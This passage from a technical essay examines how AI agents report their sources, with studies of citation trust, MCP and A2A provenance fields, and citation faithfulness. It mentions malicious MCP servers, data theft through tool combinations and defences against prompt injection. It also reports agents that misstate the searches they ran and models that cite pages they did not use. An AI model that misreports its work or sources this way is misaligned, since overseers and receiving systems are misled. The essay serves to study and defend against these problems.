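| ChatGPT | 43.2 | 4.0 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% | Not reported |

The first column covers only turns with available search queries, so ratios between the columns are approximate. It also counts results returned, and the agent may have seen only a title and a short extract of many of them. The count in *CITECHOICE* (2026) is closer to the number of pages read, because the search tool returned up to 10,000 characters of text from each page. Over 129 questions, an agent running GPT-5.4 retrieved a median of 12 documents and cited about six.

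Grok cited 1.8% of results in users' conversations and 25.5% in the API test. The prompts and model versions differed, but a gap that large suggests the product's settings affect the citation list as much as the model's judgment does. Strauss and colleagues also found large differences when they compared models on identical questions. The models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each additional page visited, and this rate varied more among each company's own models than between companies. A page's absence from the citation list is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't find it useful.

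Amani and colleagues also broke the answers into single claims and had models judge whether the text of each page backed them. The citations placed directly after a claim backed 30–46% of claims, and other citations in the same answer backed further claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had backing only in search results that the answer did not cite. Agents therefore often fail to cite a page that would have supported what they wrote. Amani and colleagues say these claims relied on the uncited results, but the evidence does not show that, because a model may know a fact from training and an uncited page may happen to agree.

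They then scored the claims for factual accuracy on a scale of up to five. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the citation next to them supported them, 3.33 when only uncited results did, and 2.84 when no retrieved page did. Whether a retrieved page supported the claim thus made more difference to accuracy than whether the agent cited that page. For a receiver, the citation is mainly useful for finding the support quickly.

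The agent's own list can also be long. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counted an average of 41 addresses per question from OpenAI's deep research agent and 113 from Google's, compared with 3 to 24 from ordinary search models. A receiver given 113 sources needs to know which claim each one goes with, because a bibliography at the end would leave it with much the same problem as the log.

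### What model APIs already return

Some providers already return both lists. OpenAI's web search tool can return every address the model consulted in a `sources` field, which developers have to request. Its `url_citation` annotations give the address, title and position of each cited page. According to the documentation, there are often more sources than citations. The output also distinguishes running a search, opening a page and searching within a page, so developers can tell which pages the model opened and which only appeared among the results. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface does not offer the complete list of sources.

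xAI, which makes Grok, draws the same line with different names. According to xAI's *Citations*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, the `citations` attribute lists every source the agent encountered, including pages it examined and judged irrelevant. The model places "inline citations" in the text and decides when and where to include them. A developer who assumed that `citations` meant cited pages would pass on the whole reading list as if the answer rested on it. With inline citations switched off, the annotations may still be there, but they list only what the agent encountered, so a field that elsewhere marks cited pages changes its meaning with a setting.

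Neither company's documentation describes a field for how much a page affected the answer. OpenAI describes its inline citations as the "most relevant" references, which could fit either reading of a reliance claim. A protocol that passes these lists on should define its citation field as a claim that the page supports the answer, since a receiver can check that.

Strauss and colleagues propose another way to tell a receiver where to look. Providers would attach a stable identifier and a relevance score to each retrieved document, so that outsiders could compare the cited pages with high-scoring pages that the agent ignored. Because the score comes from the search system, it does not depend on the model's honesty. This is a real alternative for sorting a long log. But the score can't connect a page to a particular claim, because it normally measures how well the page matches the query and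 is calculated before the answer exists.

### Citations and unearned trust

Opponents of sending claims worry that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even bad ones, and controlled experiments support this. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant search results or pages picked at random from other people's questions. Mean trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random ones raised it by about 0.13.

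Participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), by moving the mouse over a citation to display its address. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. When they checked random citations, their mean trust was 7.55, which is not statistically different from the mean for answers without citations. The undeserved trust therefore seems to depend on people not checking, though those who checked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

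In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 US adults read search answers on nine topics such as gun control and inflation. Adding reference links to AI-generated answers raised both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and invalid or invented links raised both as much as valid ones did. The rise was significant on only three of the nine topics, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to add a reliance field and hopes that readers will judge it on its merits.

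A reader can trust cited answers more in general and still reject more of the wrong ones, so self-rated trust is only part of what matters. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people and difficult factual questions, most of them yes-or-no. A fictional model gave a right or wrong answer, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to real and relevant pages. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model.

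| What participants saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, sources made people more likely to accept the model's right answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones, even though participants clicked on them in only about a quarter of cases. More than two-thirds of those shown sources still accepted the wrong answer, and they were more confident in their final answers than people who saw no sources. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, which did harm when it was wrong. For protocol design, this favours a pointer that the receiver can follow over the agent's written justification.

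The citations could not have influenced the answers in either Ding and colleagues' experiment or Kim and colleagues'. Ding and colleagues' software searched for pages only after ChatGPT had written its answer, and Kim and colleagues attached links from Perplexity to text from ChatGPT. The sources still helped Kim and colleagues' participants, because a page that contradicts an answer is useful to a reader wherever it came from. This is good evidence that a citation doesn't need to be the reason for an answer to help the reader.

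Pointers to an agent's own steps may work similarly. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments in which citations linked a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with the citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing people the code, presumably because the steps were easier to follow. Code records the whole analysis, much as a log records a whole run, so this result is some evidence that a short pointer can be more useful than the full record.

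All of these experiments used human readers, but the recipient of an agent's answer is often another program. A developer can have that program open every cited page and compare the passage with the claim, which takes little computation when an answer cites four pages. The developer could instead write a rule that raises the program's confidence whenever the citation field is filled in. The program would then accept random citations every time, without even the occasional check that Ding and colleagues' participants made.

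## The case for sending both under separate trust labels

A program that trusts an answer more whenever its citation field is filled makes a mistake, partly because nothing in the field shows who wrote it. People who want to send both kinds of provenance blame this mistake more on the field than on the claim inside it. A retrieval record lists what reached the agent, while a reliance claim names the source the model gives for its answer. Either one does harm when a receiver takes it for the other, which is easy to do when a format has a single field called "sources". The annotations in xAI's interface already have this problem, because they list cited pages under one setting and pages the agent merely encountered under another.

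An agent could instead send the answer about the technical standard in a message like the one below. The format and figures are invented for illustration.

```
answer:  1 March 2027

recorded
  vouched for by:   operator of the harness (signed)
  method:           logged outside the model
  returned:         pages A, B, C, D, E, with address, time, digest

asserted
  vouched for by:   nobody; the model wrote this text
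  method:           harness asked the model for a source per claim
  claim:            takes effect on 1 March 2027  <-  page A

computed
  vouched for by:   testing service that ran the comparison
  method:           leave-one-out, 10 reruns without each page
  answer changed:   A 0, B 0, C 9, D 0, E 0
```

Leave-one-out means removing one page, running the agent again and treating the change in its answer as that page's influence. In nine of the ten runs without page C, the caveat about products already on sale came back. Removing page A changed nothing, because page B gives the same date.

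The recorded block lists five pages, the asserted block lists A, and the computed block lists C as the page with the largest measured effect. These would contradict each other in a single list of sources, but they can all be true as labelled statements. The disagreement is also the most useful part of the message for the agent drafting the compliance plan, because it shows that the model left C out of its stated sources, and C comes from a site where anyone can post.

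Each block needs its own label, because one signature over the whole message would cover all three equally. The label must name the method and the person or organisation responsible, because methods fail in different ways. A log misses calls that bypass the recorder, and leave-one-out misses a page if another page repeats its content.

The W3C's PROV model has had a device for part of this since 2013. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that counts as an entity in its own right, so people can record where the provenance itself came from. In the notation of the earlier log, again slightly abbreviated:

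```
bundle harness-log
  used(answering, A)   ...   used(answering, E)
  wasGeneratedBy(answer, answering)
endBundle
bundle model-account
  wasDerivedFrom(answer, A)
endBundle
wasAttributedTo(harness-log, operator)
wasAttributedTo(model-account, model)
```

A separate bundle attributed to the model can now hold the derivation that nobody could compute from the log. The W3C's validity rules treat each bundle separately, so the model's statement doesn't become part of the harness's log. But PROV doesn't require anyone to attribute a bundle or to explain how its author established the contents, and a program that merges the bundles into one graph can lose the distinction between the model's statement and the log.

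Trusted Shops' *Trust Signals* describes a similar separation in a commercial protocol. The protocol puts verified facts and their verification dates in one part of the response, and the authority's interpretation of those facts in an optional `assessment` object. Unlike a model describing its sources, the authority can at least be held accountable for its interpretation.

### Hints from servers that may lie

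The closest precedent in agent protocols is the set of annotations that an MCP server can attach to each tool it offers. The March 2025 revision defined five. One is a display title, and the others are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside systems. If a server omits a hint, the default is the riskier answer.

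In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers recounted the original debate about tool annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought annotations would be useful if clients could trust them, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete files. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. Hosmer had written the change that introduced the annotations, according to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), an article on a blog that promotes a security proxy for MCP.

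As a compromise, the specification kept the annotations but called all of them hints, and it required clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them. Supporters of labelled reliance claims want something similar, so the results since then are relevant to their case.

Some clients act on the hints. Dumbris reports that Claude Code runs tools marked read-only in parallel, and that VS Code's Copilot asks for confirmation before running any tool without that mark. But many servers supply no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The maintainers add that most clients trust any server the user has installed. A rule that depends on telling trusted servers from untrusted ones has little effect in those clients.

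The MCP rule is also too coarse for an agent's answer, because it attaches trust to the sender. If the first agent's operator is reliable, that is a good reason to believe the harness's log but a much weaker reason to believe the model's account of its influences, since even an honest operator has no special insight into what influenced the model. A receiver therefore needs to know which statements came from the model, even when it trusts the company that sent them.

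### Five tests for a reliance field

In the same blog post, the maintainers propose five questions for judging new annotations. They call the questions tentative and wrote them with tools in mind, but the questions also suit a reliance field well.

They ask what a client would do differently because of the annotation. If no concrete action changes, the annotation probably doesn't belong in the protocol. A reliance claim that names a page and a passage meets this test, because the second agent can open page A, compare the dates and hold the plan for a person to review if they differ. A general statement such as "based on authoritative sources" would fail.

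They also ask whether an annotation has to be trustworthy to be useful. A wrong title gives the user a bad display name, but a client that skips a confirmation because of a false read-only hint may lose files. The harm from a false reliance claim likewise depends on what the receiver does with it. If the second agent opens page A because the model named it, a false claim wastes one check and may draw attention away from page C. If the agent instead decides that page C is harmless because the model didn't name it, a false claim leads directly to a bad plan. A sensible rule is that receivers may add a check because of an asserted link but should never skip one because of it.

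A company could instead send all three blocks between its own agents in `_meta`, a general-purpose field in MCP messages where anyone can put data under a key that begins with their own domain name. The maintainers recommend it for metadata that matters only when one organisation runs both ends, and for trying out an idea before proposing a standard. Other projects already use it this way. In an example from PEAC Protocol, a tool server returns a signed receipt in `_meta` alongside its search results. But in an open network, the next hop is often an off-the-shelf client, which will ignore keys it doesn't recognise.

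An annotation is more useful if it helps a client reason about combinations of tools. The maintainers have in mind sessions where one tool reads private data, another brings in untrusted text and a third can send messages out. Each tool may be safe alone, but together they let an attacker steal data. A reliance claim is likewise more useful when sent with the log, because the receiver can compare the two.

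Finally, the maintainers distinguish a hint from a contract. A hint should still be useful if some senders get it wrong. If a proposal's value depends on the annotation being true, they want it enforced in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. A retrieval record is worthless if the harness's operator made it up, so it is a contract and needs a signature from outside the model. A pointer to page A helps even if the model names the wrong page one time in ten, so it is a hint. A field that contained both would need two sets of rules, which is a better reason to separate them than any argument about naming.

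### What MCP and A2A define today

MCP has no standard field for either block. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, lists the `_meta` keys that the protocol reserves, and none is for provenance. The keys cover things such as the protocol version, the name and version of the software at each end, the client's capabilities, progress, logging and trace identifiers. The Model Context Protocol change list shows no changes to provenance or annotations between July and late November.

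A tool result can at least identify a document. In the Model Context Protocol draft schema of May 2026, an embedded resource carries its address, and the server can add the intended audience, the date of last modification and a priority between 0 and 1. The server sets this value before the model reads the document, so the priority can't measure how much the document influenced the answer.

Optional extensions don't fill the gap either. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* lists official repositories for authorisation, interactive interfaces, long-running tasks, agent skills, server descriptions and event subscriptions. Extensions are off by default, and an extension can become stable only after two independent implementations have worked together. A provenance extension would therefore take some time to reach a client that the sender doesn't control.

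Version 0.3 of the A2A specification, from July 2025, gave an artifact an identifier, an optional name and description, its content, a free-form metadata map and a list of extensions. It reserved none of these fields for sources. Two A2A agents could agree to put the three blocks in the metadata, but this would have the same drawback as using `_meta`.

MCP has one small trust label. The *Overview* says that the name and version each side gives for its software are self-reported, that the protocol doesn't verify them, and that implementations should not rely on them for security decisions. This warning appears only in the documentation. The fields themselves are called `clientInfo` and `serverInfo`, so a developer who looks at a live message sees no sign of it. Developers are more likely to see a label that is sent inside the message, with the block it describes.

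The closest thing to a provenance proposal is SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. (A SEP is a formal proposal to change MCP.) Existing annotations describe a tool before anyone calls it, but these would describe the data it returns. Morrow summarizes the change in the discussion of a related proposal, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025). Servers could mark results as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and give an attribution. Each item in a list of search results could have its own marks, and later requests would carry the accumulated marks.

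Under Dumbris's rules for combining them, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes-or-no mark stays on once any result has set it, and attribution accumulates across contexts. If the rules work as described, the first agent's session would end with attributions for all five pages, and the second agent's session would inherit them. Someone reading the compliance plan could then still see page C, which is an improvement on a log that stops at the first agent.

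But accumulated attribution is still a list of exposures. Pages D and E would stay on the list with the same standing as C, and the list would grow with every agent. The servers that returned the data also supply the attributions. A harness can record which server supplied an attribution, but not whether the attribution is right, so the three-block message would need to name that server as the party vouching for it.

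Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets the agenda for the group discussing these proposals, still listed SEP-1913 as a draft in July 2026. In MCP's process, a draft has a sponsor and is under informal review. The group's open questions included whether tool responses should have annotations at all. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, by kapil8811, provides trial software but was still awaiting acceptance in April 2026. It includes code for passing the marks along a chain of tools and a demonstration in which they prevent a leak between agents.

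### Comparing the model's account with the log

A receiver that has both blocks can run checks that neither allows alone. The simplest is to see whether each source the model named is in the log. If the model cites a page F that isn't there, either the model invented it or recalled it from training, or the log is incomplete. The OpenAI logs that Strauss and colleagues studied were probably incomplete in this way, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't show whether the model or the log is at fault.

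A receiver can also check whether the agent did what it reported. Vispute and Kadam designed a program for this, called a reconciler, to accompany their format for agents' stated reasons. It relies on three recorders that the agent can't switch off, and the agent can read their logs but not alter them. A wrapper around each MCP server logs every request and response, a trap in the command shell logs every command before it runs, and a background process logs changes to files.

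After the session, the reconciler matches the agent's list of steps against the logs. A step with no matching log entry suggests that the agent made it up, and an entry with no matching step suggests that the agent left out a call. The reconciler then compares tool names and inputs. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. The results go into a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which the verification process, rather than the agent, writes into the record.

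If the harness already logs the calls, the agent's own account of them adds little. Comparing that account with the log is more useful as a test of the agent's reliability, since an agent that misreports its search region may well misreport its reasons too. But Vispute and Kadam have not shown that a high fidelity score predicts accurate reasons, and they accept that the reconciler can't verify the reasons directly.

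The hardest comparison is whether a claim came from the source that the model named. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in medical agents that use MCP. In one example, an answer credits a patient's chart with the finding that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. A published trial supports the finding, but the chart does not. The paper calls this error cross-source conflation. A checker that pools all the retrieved text would miss it, because the trial supports the finding.

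Their system keeps the sources apart. It stores each tool output with a tool name, a source identifier and the text, and splits the answer into single claims. It then turns the claims and sources into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picks the source closest to each claim:

ŝ = argmaxₛ cos(q, rₛ)

Here q is the claim's vector and rₛ is the average vector of the passages from source s. A language-inference model checks whether the chosen source supports the claim, and a classifier combines the result with other signals, such as whether the source contains the claim's numbers. The system then compares the chosen source with the one named in the answer. It blocks the whole answer if any claim fails.

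Alvarez and colleagues tested it on claims from 40 recorded agent runs kept out of training, and on a harder benchmark with many sources on similar topics.

| | Held-out runs | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 361 | 263 |
| Candidate sources per claim | At most 2 | About 10 on average |
| Found the right source | 85.8% | 50.3% |
| Right source and right judgement of support | 68.1% | 22.9% |
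| Score for blocking decisions (F1) | 0.802 | 0.846 |

The 85.8% figure covers the 260 held-out claims that had an identifiable source. It is less impressive than it looks because guessing between two candidates would get at least half of them right. When there were about ten candidates, the system found the right source only half the time. It did worst, at 39.2% correct, on claims where the distractors were charts on the same topic or for the wrong patient.

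Blocking worked better, in that the system caught 138 of the 139 held-out claims that deserved blocking, but it also blocked 67 good ones. The system scored 0.802 on these decisions. MiniCheck, an existing checker that ignores sources, scored 0.783, and the difference is not statistically significant. Keeping the sources apart therefore did little to help detect unsupported claims, but it let the system name a source for each claim.

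Alvarez and colleagues also planted 50 wrong attributions, crediting chart facts to the literature or the reverse, and the system caught all 50. These were obvious swaps between two very different kinds of source. The study doesn't show how often agents misattribute claims on their own, because each recorded run had drawn on only one broad kind of source.

Given these numbers, a receiver probably shouldn't try to work out the best source for a claim on its own. If the model names page A, the receiver only has to check whether page A contains the date. Without an asserted block, it would have to choose among similar pages, a choice ProvenanceGuard got wrong half the time. In the running example, pages A and B contain the same date, so comparing text couldn't show which of them the agent took it from.

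This check depends just as much on the recorded block. When a tool output lacks a stable source identifier, ProvenanceGuard uses the tool's name instead. All five pages in the example came from the same page-fetching tool, so without separate identifiers they would merge into a single source called "fetch". For receivers to catch misattribution, a protocol has to require an identifier for each document.

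All of these checks can pass even when the citation is unfaithful. If the model produced the date from its training data and cited page A afterwards, page A would still be in the log and contain the date. The checks show only that the model could have taken the date from page A.

They are also weak at finding sources that the model left out. If the receiver subtracts the claimed sources from the logged ones, page C remains, but so do B, D and E. Someone might check all four pages. But Amani and colleagues found that assistants often cite only a small share of their search results, so a warning about every uncited result would go off constantly. In the three-block message, only the computed block separates C from the others.

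### After a second agent rewrites the answer

The labels are of little use unless they survive more than one hop. Suppose the second agent receives the message and drafts the compliance plan, and a third agent, which manages stock, acts on the plan. The second agent's model reads the three blocks as text, along with everything else in its context, and writes, "According to the standards body, the deadline is 1 March 2027." That sentence is probably true, but it omits the labels and any mention of page C.

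A worse outcome is possible if the second agent's developer builds the outgoing provenance automatically. An obvious shortcut is to collect every address that appeared in the agent's input and list it as a source:

```
recorded
  vouched for by:  operator of the second harness (signed)
  sources:         message from the first agent, page A
```

The second harness never fetched page A. It got the address from the first model's claim, but the signed block now lists the address as something a harness recorded. Nobody lied, and every signature verifies. The third agent would reasonably conclude that two agents had independently read the standards body's page, though only the first had. This is another instance of Bondar's semantic laundering, and it occurs in a format meant to prevent it.

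A careful harness would keep the first agent's message whole and record only that it arrived:

```
recorded
  vouched for by:  operator of the second harness (signed)
  received:        message m1 from the first agent
    within m1, asserted (text written by the first model):
      takes effect on 1 March 2027  <-  page A
```

The claim stays inside the message that contained it, as a quotation stays inside quotation marks. Copying, signing or forwarding it leaves its label unchanged. The label should change only if someone does new work, for instance if the second harness fetches page A itself and adds its own entry. SEP-1913 has a similar rule for sensitivity, which can only rise as data moves. Reliability needs the opposite rule, so that passing a statement on never makes it look better established.

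The harness can pass the nested blocks along without sending them through the model, so the model can't garble them. But the harness can't tell which incoming blocks belong to which sentences of the new plan. It can attach all of them to the whole plan, which preserves the labels but brings back the long list that reliance claims were supposed to shorten. Or it can ask the second model which claims it relied on, but the answer is another assertion by a model. Each hop adds one of these assertions, so a chain of ten agents may have reliable records of every message and still depend on ten models' accounts of how the messages fit together.

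Labels that always survive can lose their value in another way. Under the rule that a mark stays on once any result sets it, one page from the open web marks the rest of the session. If missing marks also defaulted to the worst case, as they do for tools, one server that supplied none would have the same effect. Most agents that search the web would then carry the mark almost all the time, and a receiver that stopped for every marked message would get little work done.

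Even an intact label does nothing if the receiver ignores it, and experiments give mixed evidence on how models treat such cues. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that models given conflicting web pages on contested questions relied heavily on each page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from altering untrusted text so that its origin was visible throughout, for example by putting a special character between the words. This reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in the text from more than 50% to less than 2%. However, ignoring instructions is simpler than giving a source the right amount of weight, and both experiments used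 models that are now several generations old.

The MCP maintainers advise against depending on the model for this. In their view, annotations can't make a model resist malicious text, but they can help the software around it decide when to require approval. They say firm guarantees should come from controls such as sandboxing. The stock agent's developer could follow that advice with a few lines of ordinary code that hold any product withdrawal until a harness has fetched the deadline's source page and found the date on it. This check would catch an invented deadline but not the missing caveat, because the date on page A is correct.

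## How often models misstate which sources they used

How often reliance claims are wrong partly determines whether they are worth sending. A model may name a source that had no influence on its answer, or omit one that did, as the first agent omitted page C. In the running example, the omission does more harm, because the date is correct whether or not it came from page A.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) defines both errors so that software can count them. A model answers a question once with information that suggests a particular answer, then four times without it. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. It counts as not influential if the model gave a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. Failing to name influential information is an omission,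 and naming information that wasn't influential is a false attribution.

A model can misstate its sources by omitting one that shaped its answer or by naming one that didn't. A study that counts only one of these errors can make a model look better than it is, because a model can easily avoid omissions by naming everything it read, or avoid false attributions by naming nothing.

### Copying the answer's words into another page

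*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the planting probe to test for false attribution. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) The model first answers a question from a few passages, with citations. The experimenters then copy a few words of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for that statement, and ask the question again. The copied words add no new information, so if the model now cites the altered passage, Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign of post-rationalisation.

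The experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant without citing it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. But the experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited these passages unaltered.

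Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, add that control and subtract it:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

Khan and Bhuyan's base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. It answers each question from five passages and must end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, it correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cites an article about him. They then add four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gives the same answer but now cites the cartoon, although the Ledger article is still among the five passages.

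The control mattered for only one of the three places where they planted words. In their main test, they planted them in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. Deleting the words restores the original text exactly, and the model always picked its most probable next word, so the control run would just repeat the first answer. The control rate, which is how often the model cites the passage without the planted words, is therefore zero. When they swapped in a passage from a different question, the model cited it without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the base model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. The control rate there is 100%, so the high rate isn't evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

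The table shows how often planting moved the citation in the main test, for the base model and three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
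| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The developers trained the agents with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding final answers that matched a reference. No reward depended on whether a citation named the passage behind the sentence, so there was little reason to expect the citations to improve. In 11 of the 12 comparisons with the base model, the difference was not statistically significant. In the other, R-Search on RAGTruth, the agent did three points worse.

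The samples were only large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of two or three points from the training. Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same passages. This allowed a clean comparison of how the models cite, but it removed the searching that the agents were trained to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The experiment didn't test how these agents cite pages they have chosen themselves.

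The low rates on RAGTruth may be the most relevant to agents that read the open web. But RAGTruth's answers are also longer than those in the other sets, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains the low rates.

### Whether the original citation was unfaithful

Khan and Bhuyan's test supports the claim that four copied words can move about one citation in seven on two of the three Wikipedia sets. This is narrower than their summary that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

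Suppose the model took Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times. Its first citation was then faithful, even though its second wrongly named the cartoon because the words appeared there. To show that the first citation was unfaithful, someone would have to remove or change the Ledger article and check whether the model still gave the name, which the planting probe never does.

Even the second citation may be defensible, since the prompt told the model to use only the passages and to give one citation per sentence, and the altered passage did contain words from the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The defence seems weak in the Joker case, because the planted fragment breaks off before naming a role. Wallat and colleagues also caution that their own version assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives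 at its answer.

The probe can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that recalled Ledger's name from training and cited the Ledger article because it was the best match would pass as long as the citation did not change. The measured rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on unfaithful citation. It shows how easily wording alone attracts a citation, which is still a good reason not to treat a citation as evidence that the source influenced the answer.

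### Changing a fact in the pages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test influence more directly, by value substitution. They take a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. In the running example, they would change 2027 to 2029 on every page that gives the date. If the agent now answers 2029, it is following the pages, and if it still answers 2027, it is using parametric memory.

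When Abbas and colleagues changed the passages they gave Qwen2.5-7B to date the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967. When they changed the date of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still answered 1977, the correct year, and cited three of the passages for its answer.

The test covered six open models, with 800 questions each. About a fifth of the cases were discarded as undetermined, mostly because the answer contained neither date.

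| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 (44%) | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 (95%) | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 (100%) | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 (89%) | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 (94%) | 98% |

The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims taken from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used a passage. Within the Qwen family, larger models tend to answer from memory more often, but the family matters too, since Llama-3.1-8B does so more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size.

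The rates rise as the experimenters move the date further. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when they moved it by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so Abbas and colleagues consider the smallest change the best guide to ordinary use.

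Other details of the method also affected the rates. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the dates in passage titles, which left the true date visible and roughly doubled their estimates. Showing the model four worked examples instead of none raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B output the false date with a comment that it looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

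Value substitution also detects reliance on memory only when the model's memory overrides the pages. In ordinary use the two usually agree, and removing the passages gives a very different figure. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B could still produce the original value for 220 of 425 claims. If "used" means that the answer would have been different without the pages, as Zhou and colleagues define it, the model did not use the pages for the value in about half of the claims. It nevertheless attached citations to nearly all of these claims. But when the passages contradicted what it knew, it followed them for 191 of the 220 claims it could answer from memory.

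The estimated rate of false attribution for this model is either about 8% or about 50%, depending on the counterfactual. If page A turns out to contain an error, value substitution tests whether the agent would have copied it. Checking whether the agent's answer is independent of page A requires a run without the page. A protocol field called "relied on" would have to specify which of these it means.

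### Why support checks miss unfaithful citations

A receiver can't catch this error by checking whether the cited page supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues tested this check with an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text implies another. They measured how often the checker rated a randomly chosen claim from the passages as better supported than a randomly chosen claim from memory, where 0.5 is chance. Across the six models, it scored between 0.45 and 0.55. Three other checkers did no better, and the mean over all 24 pairs of model and checker was 0.53.

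Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. The source then supports the claim, so a support check correctly passes. The argument is convincing for ordinary use.

But it doesn't fully explain the experimental result. The experimenters had removed the true date from every passage, so the claims from memory contradicted the passages they cited. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed date for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. A plain text search for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker gave the claims from memory higher support scores on average (0.329 against 0.214), presumably because its scores reflected the shared topic and not the date.

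The experiment also suggests that an entailment checker may miss a wrong date, so a receiver is better off comparing dates directly. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods of detecting answers from memory and found none accurate enough to act on.

### How a model produces a citation

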